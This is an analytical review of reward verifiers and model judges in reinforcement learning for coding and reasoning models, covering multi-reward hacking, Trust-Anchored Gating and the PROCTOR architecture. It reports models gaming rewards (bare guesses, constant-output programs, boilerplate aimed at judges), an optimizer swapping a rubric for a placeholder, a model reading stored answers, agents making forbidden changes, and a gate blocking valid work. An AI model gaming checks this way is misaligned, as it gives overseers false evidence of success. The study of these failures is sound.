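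Tests sometimes don't match the instructions. In one task, the instructions describe a physics package that fails to load when an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations, so a model could pass them without fixing the bug. Another task asks for code to delete a dataset, and its tests require an output message containing a typo that the instructions never mention, so a correct solution that spells the message properly would fail.

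The Qwen judge is an agent that can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to work from and whether the tests match them. The team compared its verdicts with human annotations and tried several versions, using different models, numbers of votes and reference material. The version with the best overall score on matching saw worked examples and the original human fix, and took a majority of three votes:

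| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Are the instructions clear? | 100% | 83.1% |
| Do the tests match the instructions? | 75.9% | 87.2% |

If a positive verdict means a good task, as the names of the measures suggest, the judge recognised 87% of the tasks with matching tests, but about a quarter of the tasks it passed had tests that didn't match. Without the human fix, precision rose and recall fell, both to 78.7%. The judge is therefore a useful filter, but it still passes many bad tasks.

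Filtering still helped in training. A Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The training used reinforcement learning, but the judge only chose the tasks beforehand and contributed nothing to the reward, so the model could gain nothing by learning to satisfy the judge's criteria.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches that existing tests accept. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to be incorrect, and Rajan ran the projects' tests on them. At least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. On training tasks from *R2E-Gym*, where Claude had only one try per task, the figure was 4 of 16, or 25.0%. The test runs show that these patches passed, but the claim that they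 were wrong seems to rest on Claude's intent to write incorrect ones.

The rates are rough because the samples are small and the first covers only two projects. Rajan found some support in public results, where 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved the vulnerable tasks about 14 percentage points more often than the others, after adjusting for difficulty. But all the submissions were tested on the same 49 tasks, so their number doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

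To repair 11 tasks with middling quality scores, Rajan had a language model write more tests and a judge decide whether each new test would catch the known wrong patches. The judge followed a method from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), in which a model must state its premises and trace the program's steps before giving a verdict. The judge reported success on 10 of the 11 tasks.

Most of that success was illusory. Rajan ran eight of the tests that the judge had approved, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution, and one could not run for technical reasons. In one case, the new test expected Django's `escape` function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. The judge reasoned about what the test would check but missed that the test's premise was false. *Agentic Code Reasoning* reports a similar error in a related task, where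 the judge assumed what a function did instead of tracing it fully.

Rajan then put a gate in front of the judge. Every new test first had to pass on the correct solution, and a failure prompted the model to write another. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed at the gate, a defect rate of 61.9%. The results for the 11 tasks show how much each part contributed:

| Procedure | Tasks upgraded |
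|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, no retries | 3 of 11 |
| Gate and judge, with retries | 9 of 11 |

The first row has the highest value and is the least reliable. The second is projected from the tests the model had already written, and the third comes from a full run with the gate in place.

This is good evidence that running code catches errors that a judge misses, but weaker evidence for the reverse. Even in the last row, the judge alone decides whether a new test would block the wrong patch, though running the test on the patch would settle it. Rajan did this when checking eight tests, but not in the repair procedure itself. The figure will depend partly on the judge's opinion until someone does this for all nine upgraded tasks.

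### Finished attempts and models that adapt

In most of these studies, the patches already exist when the verifier scores them, so the proof at the start of the section applies to any rule that requires every check to pass. Selection favours patches that exploit a weakness in the verifier, but only among those the coding model would have written anyway. A verifier can therefore do well at selection because nobody has yet rewarded a model for exploiting its weaknesses.

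In the Scale study, patches that failed the benchmark's tests usually still scored well on the integrity criteria, which check for cheating. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret these patches as honest attempts that fell short. These criteria therefore had little cheating to detect, and the high scores don't show how well the criteria would catch a model that had learned to special-case the tests and disguise the result as ordinary code. Raghavendra and colleagues leave the use of rubrics as training rewards to future work and name reward hacking among the difficulties.

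When the Qwen Team trained models on test results, it needed an additional monitor to penalise shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. *SWE-RM* (2025) accepts that combining tests with a judge improves selection, but argues that selecting well isn't enough to show that a judge is good, because accuracy and calibration matter equally.

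## The case that adding scores together creates a new fault

Once a model trains on the combined score, an extra check can do harm even if it measures exactly what the developer intended. Li and colleagues call this failure multi-reward hacking. The total score rises while performance on the main goal falls, because the auxiliary check is easier to satisfy and is therefore a more reliable source of reward. Reward hacking usually exploits a flaw in one check, but here the harm can come from how the scores are combined.

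In one of their examples, the small model Qwen3-1.7B has to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the right answer, 4. After training on correctness plus brevity, where any answer under 200 tokens counted as brief, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens. Both checks worked on this answer. The correctness check marked it wrong and the length check marked it short, so it earned half of the available reward.

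### A model of guessing and solving

The theory uses a model of training simple enough to check by hand. For each problem, the language model chooses among three actions. One never earns any reward. The other two are Guess, which always satisfies the auxiliary check, and Solve, which tries to satisfy the primary check. If the primary check is correctness and the auxiliary check is brevity, Guess writes a bare answer and Solve works the problem out.

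Two numbers describe the problem. The compatibility, η, is the chance that an attempt satisfies both checks at once, and it is the same for both actions. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that Solve gets a correct answer when it doesn't satisfy both checks. Li and colleagues simulate training with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, which gives these outcomes under a plain sum:

| Outcome | Reward | Guess | Solve |
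|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Correct but long | 1 | 0% | 81% |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| **Expected reward** | | **1.10** | **1.01** |

Solve is right 91% of the time and Guess 10% of the time, yet Guess has the higher expected reward. The difference comes entirely from the 9% of cases in which Solve fails and earns nothing, since Guess never comes away empty-handed. For a combination rule *f* that treats the two checks alike, the general formula is

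Guess's expected reward − Solve's = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (f(1,0) − f(0,0))

where f(1,0) is the reward for satisfying one check and f(0,0) the reward for satisfying neither. With these numbers it gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The difference is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, so Solve loses even if it almost always succeeds.

### Why training ends with the guess

For training with GRPO, the theorem says that if the combination rule treats the checks alike, pays more for one satisfied check than for none, and never pays less when another check is satisfied, then

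probability of Guess → 1 as training continues

for any η and ρ below 1 and any starting point, including one where the model strongly prefers Solve. The theorem describes the average course of training, with each random update replaced by its expected value.

To prove this, Li and colleagues compare the two actions using the same random draws. With probability η, an attempt satisfies both checks whichever action the model chose. Otherwise, Guess always earns credit for one check, while Solve earns the same credit with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. Guess's reward is therefore never lower than Solve's and is sometimes higher. If the other attempts in the group stay the same, raising an attempt's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage. So Guess has the higher average advantage, however likely the model currently is to choose each action.

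The average advantages must also balance:

P(Guess) × A(Guess) + P(Solve) × A(Solve) + P(Nothing) × A(Nothing) = 0

where P is how often the model chooses an action and A is that action's average advantage. Early in training, Guess and Solve can both have positive advantages at the expense of the action that earns nothing. Once that action has almost disappeared, only Guess and Solve are left to balance each other. Guess has the higher advantage, so its advantage must be positive and Solve's negative, and training gradually eliminates Solve.

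This can look like success to a developer who stops watching early. In a simulation that starts with 45% Solve and 5% Guess, Solve becomes more common before Guess takes over. After about 10,000 updates, the model guesses at least 99% of the time.

Whether the result is a fault depends on what the developer wanted. Someone who values a short answer as much as a correct one should prefer Guess, since 1.10 is more than 1.01. If correctness deserves 90% of the weight and brevity 10%, Solve scores 0.83 and Guess 0.19, and training has gone badly wrong. Few developers would weight the two equally, as the plain sum does, so the natural reply is to choose better weights.

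### Why a lower weight may not help

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Solve has the higher expected reward, so a training method that maximised expected reward would favour it. GRPO can still favour Guess because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, all are wrong, and only one is short. The short answer earns the brevity weight and the others earn nothing. The weight cancels out of the calculation, so the short answer's advantage is √7, or about +2.6, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001.

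A small weight therefore works only where the model often succeeds at the main task. Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be before training leads to Guess, assuming groups of eight and checks that no attempt can satisfy together (η = 0). If Solve succeeds 70% of the time, the auxiliary weight must stay below about 88% of the primary one. At a 50% success rate, the limit is 52% or 29%, depending on which action the model mostly takes at the start. At 30%, the limit is 21% for a model that starts out mostly solving, but if it starts out mostly guessing, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the primary one leads to Guess. Problems in training sets vary widely in difficulty, so a weight that is safe for most of them can still reward guessing on the hardest.

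The experiments support this. On Qwen3-1.7B, the team paired correctness with a reward for giving a negative number as the final answer and tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. With every weight, almost all final answers eventually became negative and accuracy fell to 2–3%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. Lower weights only delayed this collapse. The larger Qwen3-4B avoided it with this particular reward when correctness was weighted 0.9 and the auxiliary reward 0.1, but a developer could hardly have known in advance that the same weights would be safe for one model and not for the other.

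Another option is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small weights stay small. In the model, it favours Solve whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary one is below ρ. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would still favour guessing on problems where Solve succeeds less than about 11% of the time. The experiments used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it failed, so they don't show how well it would work with a low auxiliary weight.

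### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested the theory on mathematics problems and on programming problems, always with correctness as the primary check. They used four auxiliary rewards:

- *Brief*: the answer to a mathematics problem is under 200 tokens long.
- *Negative*: the final answer is a negative number. This imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative.
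- *Fast*: the program runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- *No-op*: the program exits within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed on these problems.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B as pass@4, the share of held-out problems that at least one of four attempts solves. The team didn't run every rule on the programming problems.

| Training reward | Brief | Negative | Fast | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
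| None (original model) | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Weighted sum (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.213 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Both checks required | 0.219 | 0.051 | – | – |
| Constrained | 0.222 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Each check normalised | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

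With the plain sum and the brevity reward, the average answer shrank to nine tokens. The model had stopped working through the problems and was filling a template with a guess. It still solved more problems than the original model, probably because answers were limited to 512 tokens. The original model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so the limit must have cut many of them short.

The constrained rule adjusts the brevity weight during training, raising it while fewer than half of the answers are short and lowering it once more than half are. After the model passed that target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty updates, and after that only correct answers earned reward. The model still ended up giving nine-token guesses, presumably because by the time the weight reached zero it wrote so few worked solutions that training had almost none to reinforce.

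Normalising each check separately, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed, didn't prevent the collapse either. The theorem doesn't cover this method, because an attempt's advantage depends on which check it satisfied and not only on its total. In the model, normalising separately can even protect Solve. With a primary success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, training can settle on Solve once the compatibility exceeds about 0.18. The evidence against normalising separately is therefore experimental, and a different pair of checks could give a different result.

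More surprisingly, requiring both checks also failed, although this rule doesn't reward an answer just for being short. It doesn't reward correct but long answers either, and the original model almost never wrote answers that were both correct and short. About a fifth of the trained model's bare guesses were right, so guessing was probably the most reliable way to get any reward.

Li and colleagues added a penalty to the plain sum to keep the model close to its original behaviour. A small penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one stopped the model from learning much.

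Programming is closer to what composite verifiers usually judge. Training on the plain sum of the correctness and speed rewards cut the average running time of Qwen3-4B's programs from 486 to 63 milliseconds, but many of those programs were wrong. One of the smaller model's programs printed a constant without reading its input. Still, 20.1% of Qwen3-4B's attempts were both correct and faster than a human-written reference, compared with 16.4% after training on correctness alone, so a developer who could discard the failures would have gained slightly. On the smaller model, the same share fell from 10.3% to 4.3%.

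The brevity reward did less damage in some other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, began giving very short answers early in training but partly recovered. It finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% after training on correctness alone. The harm from the reward for negative answers was harder to notice in this model, because accuracy matched that of ordinary training for most of the run before falling to 4.4%.

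### Trust-Anchored Gating

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating, which makes one check the anchor and pays for the other checks only when an attempt satisfies it. The formula is

reward = anchor × (1 + λ₁ × check 1 + … + λₙ × check n) / (1 + λ₁ + … + λₙ)

where each λ sets how much an auxiliary check matters. With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only auxiliary check and λ = 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer 0.5 and a wrong answer nothing. In the earlier example, Guess now expects 0.10 and Solve about 0.51. A second theorem shows that training then converges to Solve for any positive λ, as long as Solve sometimes succeeds (ρ > 0).

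This resembles the gates described earlier, but a correct answer that fails every auxiliary check still earns some credit, whereas it would earn none if all checks were required. That difference probably explains why gating preserved the worked solutions and requiring every check didn't.

With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 under gating and 0.220 under the plain sum, compared with 0.634 after training on correctness alone. Its answers under gating were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. On the programming problems, gating matched ordinary training in correctness and slightly reduced running times. In one case the model replaced a slow nested loop with a faster single pass over the data.

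With gating, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were still short and wrong. After training on correctness alone, only 11% were short, whether right or wrong. Gating gives a correct short answer a higher reward than a correct long one, so training can still encourage brevity at the risk of error. Accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, so the exact setting mattered little.

The results on Llama models were mixed. With the brevity reward, gating had little advantage over the plain sum. Llama-3.1-8B reached 62.7% accuracy under gating and between 55% and 62% under the plain sum, both well below the 76.6% it reached on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, the plain sum reduced accuracy to 6.1%, while gating kept it at 78.5%.

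#### Choosing the anchor

Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor without deciding in advance which check is primary. They train a copy of the original model on each check alone for 300 updates and measure how far each copy has moved:

drift = average over the copy's text of log(probability under the copy / probability under the original model), per token

The check with the smallest drift becomes the anchor. The idea is that an exploitable check leads the model to behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering every question with the same negative number. The original model gives such text a very low probability, so the drift is large. On Qwen3-1.7B, training for brevity produced a drift of 3.47, compared with 0.29 for correctness. Correctness had the smaller drift in every setting tested.

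The choice of anchor depends on which model wrote the text used for the measurement. Measuring the difference on the original model's text instead gave scores of 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness on Qwen3-4B, which would have made brevity the anchor. The original model almost never writes a bare guess, so its text doesn't show how much more often the copy writes one.

Low drift is weak evidence that a check is important. If almost every program already passes a linter, training on the linter alone gives almost no signal, so the model hardly changes. The procedure could then choose the linter over the tests as the anchor. A developer who knows that correctness matters most can skip this step and put the tests in the gate.

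### When a judge pays for failed code

A judge's score can cause a similar problem if it is added to a check that code must pass. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, which tells another model the function's name and inputs. In an early version of the system, the reward was

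reward = format score + share of test questions answered with the tool + 0.5 × judge's score

If the schema named a function that the code didn't contain, nobody could call the tool, and a mechanical check gave it zero. The judge's scoring rule only halved the score for the same fault. If the judge still gave such a tool 0.4, it would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 despite being unusable.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the group. Working tools score far more than 0.2, so if the group contains several of them, training will discourage the broken one. But if the other seven tools in a group of eight score zero, the broken tool gets an advantage of about +2.6. Lowering the judge's weight from 0.5 to 0.05 wouldn't change that advantage, for the same reason that a low weight on brevity didn't help on hard problems.

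Tam and colleagues worked out this example after a training run failed. The share of tools with a missing function had fallen from 23.4% to zero by the fifth update. It then rose to 13.5% at the sixth and 14.1% at the seventh, and average accuracy on the test questions fell from 66% to 33%. The total reward had been rising until then, so a developer who watched only the total would have had no warning.

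The 0.2 doesn't directly explain the failure, however, because the system stopped broken attempts before the judge scored them. Tam and colleagues suggest that the judge contributed indirectly by favoring code divided into several helper functions, a style the model took so far that the function named in the schema no longer existed. The failure also followed an update to the model that tries out the tools, although tools that reached this stage scored almost as well as before. One short run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

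They recommend giving an attempt no credit from the judge if it fails the mechanical check, or using the judge only to break ties among attempts that pass. The judge still helped in a later version of the system, where removing it reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 78% to 68%.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the practitioner's book behind the gradual gate described earlier, reports a longer failure with a search agent. The agent earned credit for a correct answer and for basing its answer on the documents it retrieved, and lost credit for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid commands. Each part counted whether or not the answer was correct. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50.

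The run collapsed at update 1,302. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at update 1,416. The gradual gate fixed the problem.

A later comparison makes the diagnosis less certain. The ungated sum alone doesn't seem to guarantee a collapse, since a run that used it didn't collapse, although its results were worse than with the gate. A run rewarded only for correctness did collapse, after making more and more unnecessary searches. The auxiliary rewards helped to keep training going here, whereas in the experiments of Li and colleagues training on correctness alone was among the best options. Both results are compatible with a gate, which keeps the auxiliary rewards but makes them depend on the main one.

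### How far the argument reaches

The claim that accurate checks become harmful when combined has weaker support than the experiments as a whole appear to provide. The reward for negative answers was a deliberate grader flaw, and no correct program could earn the reward for exiting within 3 milliseconds. Only the brevity and speed rewards measured qualities that a developer might reasonably want. Experiments with those two rewards still show large losses, especially in the smaller models, but the worst collapses came from rewards that no careful developer would choose.

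None of the experiments added a linter or a model judge to the tests, so applying the result to typical composite verifiers is an inference. A linter resembles the brevity reward in that an almost empty program can easily satisfy it. But most correct programs can also be made tidy, so correctness and tidiness are much more compatible than correctness and extreme brevity. In the model, high compatibility makes the drift very slow. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, Guess still has the higher expected reward, 1.80 to 1.70, but from one starting point it needed about a million updates to take over. The experiments ran for 500 updates. The step sizes aren't comparable, but a drift that slow might never matter in practice.

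The effect of adding a model judge depends on what it rewards. If it grades correctness as well as style, a model that guesses earns less from the judge than it would from a length limit, and the judge and the tests may reinforce each other. If a confident comment is enough to raise the judge's score, as in the experiments of Moon and colleagues, the model being trained can easily earn reward that has little to do with whether its code works.

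The remedy also assumes one main goal. A developer may need code that is both correct and secure, and Li and colleagues leave multiple primary checks to future work. Both checks could go in the gate, but if the model rarely passes both at the start, most attempts get no reward. Verma warns of the same problem with a single gate when the model almost never gets the answer right, and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

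Finally, a gate makes all credit depend on the primary check, so it helps only if that check is sound. Patch C, the reward hack from the login example, still scores highest under Trust-Anchored Gating, as it did under the earlier rules. When the anchor is passing every test and λ = 1 for both static analysis and the judge, patch C scores 0.97 and the correct patch A scores 0.73. If a faulty test fails a correct patch, the judge's score can't restore the lost credit.

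## The case for letting mechanical checks overrule the model judge

Under Trust-Anchored Gating, an attempt that fails the anchor earns nothing, so a judge's high score can't make up for a failed test. Some developers want the same principle wherever a system acts on a judge's verdict, so that when a mechanical check (one that follows fixed rules, such as a test or a parser) rejects an output, the judge can't overrule it. For example, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks forms of verification by strength, with deterministic assertions at the top and a model judge in fourth place.

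Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, makes the fullest argument for this view, based on several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts. In these systems, which review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code quality, one model edits another's instructions and keeps the edits that score better. Wahi would keep model judges, which he regards as the only scalable way to assess meaning, but he objects to giving them the last word. A judge that is occasionally wrong does limited harm when its verdict is one input among several, but an optimizer that needs only the judge's approval will find the cases where the judge is wrong and exploit them.

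This argument depends on the judge's errors being systematic, since an optimizer can't learn to exploit random ones. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. The judge had identified the faulty construct but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped. In another case, the optimizer made the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the model was no better at finding defects.

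*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a similarly consistent error in a GPT-4.1-mini judge of simulated customer-service conversations. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them, so its errors were mostly not random. Based on human labels for a sample of 120, it wrongly passed about 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes the bias towards approval as common but not universal. One mathematics reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

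### How PROCTOR orders its checks

PROCTOR is the architecture that Wahi built in response. An orchestrator is the only component that can run evaluations or change files. The other three are models without tools: a Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and a Teacher grades the edit against a rubric. The Teacher is therefore the model judge. Each edit goes through three gates:

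1. Mechanical checks limit the number of changes and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still parses and asks for the same output format. They cost almost nothing.
2. The Teacher assesses whether the edit is general, coherent, concise and possible to follow. This takes thousands of tokens.
3. The orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the evaluation and reverts the edit if the pass rate on the training cases has fallen. This can take tens of millions of tokens.

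With M for the mechanical checks and T for the Teacher's verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the rules are

apply the edit only if M × T = 1

keep it only if new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

The first rule is the usual requirement that every check pass. The Teacher can therefore block an edit that passes the mechanical checks, but it can't approve one that fails them. After a rejection, the Optimizer may try again up to three times, and an edit revised to meet the Teacher's objections must pass the mechanical checks again.

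Wahi lets the mechanical checks overrule the model judge because the Optimizer writes its edits for the Teacher to approve, and persuasive wording could sway the Teacher but can't reverse a mechanical rejection. Fixed rules can still be wrong, though. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, and ordinary error-handling code in the scoring software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 everywhere. Because those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's own scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the empty rubric.

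Over roughly fifty rounds of editing, Wahi's gates logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three other edits told the target model to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. One was the empty rubric. The last involved a test case that could not be passed honestly because its reference answer was accidentally wrong. A model had passed it by reading stored answers, and Wahi now plants impossible cases to expose cheating.

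These numbers are weak evidence of how often a judge needs overruling. The mechanical checks run before the Teacher sees an edit, so nobody knows whether it would have approved the edits they stopped. Wahi also counts the empty rubric among the gates' successes, although he says only a human audit caught it. The six regressions are better evidence, since the Teacher had approved those edits and the rerun overturned its decision. But in the suites with free-form contract work, another model judge decides whether each case passes, so a model still makes the final decision.

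Wahi leaves any comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper. The evidence so far comes from a single author and one proprietary model family, on internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The test suites contain 9 to 100 cases, each usually run once.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

A developer who could fix the judge would have less reason to limit its authority. Wahi tried this with a judge that rates code directories from 1 to 5, comparing its ratings with reference scores for 54 directories:

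| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions in frontend code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

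Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not help. The sixth version kept the wording and reversed the output order, so that the explanation came before the score. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a judge that gives the score first then writes an explanation to justify it. Wahi concludes that a judge can fail to follow the rubric's text but must follow a fixed output order.

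The improvement is three directories over the original rubric, or five over the previous round. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The final prompt matched the reference on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning but on only 52% of the full set. Wahi considers replication with other model families the most valuable follow-up. In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), he adds that the result doesn't mean rubric changes are generally ineffective. Raghavendra and colleagues' repository-based rubrics did help a judge choose better patches.

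In the sixth round, too, the judge alone determined the score. The result supports constraining how a judge works, but the round didn't test letting another check overrule the judge.

### A gate that made no difference in training

A rule is non-compensatory if, unlike in a weighted sum, strength on one criterion can't make up for failure on another. Zhang and colleagues, whose rule for choosing answers appeared earlier among the tie-breaks, first tried a non-compensatory rule as a training reward. They scored every step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities, including logical validity and factual support in retrieved documents, and made those two a gate:

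step reward = weighted average of all seven scores, if logic and facts are both at least 0.5

step reward = the lower of logic and facts, otherwise

Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. It identifies Qatar but says that Qatar's capital is Dubai. That false step might score 0.9 for logic, 0.1 for facts and 0.8 for each of the other qualities. With weights of 0.2 each for logic and facts, the weighted average would be 0.68, but the gate cuts the reward to 0.1.

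Training with this reward did not improve accuracy on new questions over plain GRPO. In a small corrected run, the gated version answered 19 of 100 HotpotQA questions exactly right and plain GRPO answered 18. Removing any one of the seven qualities changed the result by at most one question.

Zhang and colleagues blame the fact that the gate still reduces everything to one number before training uses it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Trust-Anchored Gating also produces one number and did help. The details of the reward suggest other reasons. An attempt's total was

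total = 3 × outcome score + 0.5 × format score + average step reward

If the outcome score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one, so the gate can only affect comparisons between two correct answers or two wrong ones. The full training runs also used groups of two attempts, for which GRPO gives almost the same pair of advantages however far apart the scores are, so the gate mattered only when it reversed the order of the two.

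The formula can even reward a step for failing the gate. A step that scores 0.45 on both logic and facts and zero on everything else earns 0.45. If both scores rise to 0.5, the step passes the gate and its reward drops to 0.2. So the null result is weak evidence against gates in training. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps a non-compensatory constraint during training in another way. It confines a reward model's scores to bands set by a verifier, so the scores only distinguish among answers with the same verdict.

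### Moving the constraint to the final choice

Zhang and colleagues then applied the constraint when choosing among finished answers. On HotpotQA, the most common answer is the default. The judge's preferred answer can replace the default only if it appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the default doesn't. If neither appears, the system can return a repaired answer that does. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has no documents to search, so the system recomputes the answer, checks it, and falls back on the most common answer if that fails.

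They also tried the HotpotQA rule on a separate set of 30 questions after fixing every detail of it. The table shows the number of correct answers on that set and on GSM8K:

| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K, of 500 | HotpotQA, separate set of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 277 | 4 |
| Most common answer | 279 | 6 |
| Judge with a free choice | 284 | 3 |
| Constrained rule | 291 | 8 |

The last column seems to support the argument most strongly, but the differences are small. When the judge could choose freely, it did worse than a simple vote. The constrained rule beat the vote by two questions and the free judge by five (p = 0.06). It kept the most common answer on 22 questions, took the judge's choice on four and a repaired answer on four, and never replaced a correct default with a wrong answer.

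The GSM8K result is based on more questions but has less to do with judges, because the rule for mathematics doesn't use the judge's preference. The gain may simply come from solving the problem again. The difference from the free judge could also be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Zhang and colleagues used one small model, one judge and one training seed. They released their predictions and name a preregistered replication with several seeds as the next step. No one appears to have independently replicated their result or Wahi's yet. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers: before trying to improve a judge, developers should decide which default it has to beat and what evidence it needs to do so, then record how often it succeeds.

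### What a veto leaves unchecked

As Wahi points out in the later paper, a failed parser check can settle that the format is wrong, but a passed one is little evidence that the content is right. A veto can stop only the faults that the check's author thought to test for. Patch C from the login example passes every test and static analysis check, so only the judge could stop it. Mechanical checks should therefore overrule the judge when they reject a patch, but not when they pass it.

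Im's study of agents that could change bookings and orders shows both the value of such a veto and its limits. Im compared the judges with a rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one took place. In 11 of the 120 labelled conversations, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy protected. The rule caught all 11, while the GPT-4.1-mini judge passed them all, even with the policy in its prompt.

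OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. With the policy document it caught every one, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human annotators considered correct in every respect. The rule failed two of those. The rule had an advantage, though, because the benchmark supplied it with information about whether a change was called for, which the judges didn't have.

The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent needed to make a change and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which also lets fixed rules block an agent's actions, similarly found that results depend on which rules are chosen. One of its four rules, on eligibility for cancellation, accounts for most of the improvement in task success.

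Fixed rules can also look more thorough than they are. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a catalogue of agent tasks with mechanical checks. One check treats prose as readable if its sentences average at most 25 words. The paper reports 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. One of those checks accepted an operations manual that had all the required headings but no text under them.

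For this reason, Wahi separates detecting a fault from having the authority to reject. A test, a judge or a planted impossible case can each flag a possible fault, but the developer still has to decide whether the system should then reject the output, undo a change, stop the run or ask for an independent review, depending on how strong the evidence is. A parse failure could justify automatic rejection, while a failed test with a doubtful expected value might only justify a review. The paper reports no new experiments with language models. Wahi also designed PROCTOR, so the paper refines his own position and isn't an independent assessment of it.

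### When the check with the veto is wrong

A veto also makes a check's false rejections final. In a mild case from PROCTOR's own records, the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples per edit, but the mechanical check rejected any edit with more than one. This mismatch caused both rejections for too many examples. Developers may be slow to notice such faults. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by hand, and the checks' documentation disclosed three of the four that made a check too lenient but neither of the two that made one too strict. Six cases are very few, but it is plausible that people writing a check think about the faults it might miss and rarely about the valid work it might reject.

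Giving a check the power to block changes can turn a minor defect in it into a failed task. Im gave some agents a gate that could block changes to the database, and it didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one conversation, the gate rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because the text it received didn't confirm the order's status. The records included the status, but the surrounding software had cut them off before that point. When the same gate could only record objections, changes went ahead. The gate used a model to decide, so this isn't direct evidence about mechanical vetoes, but a test run on incomplete data could block correct work in the same way.

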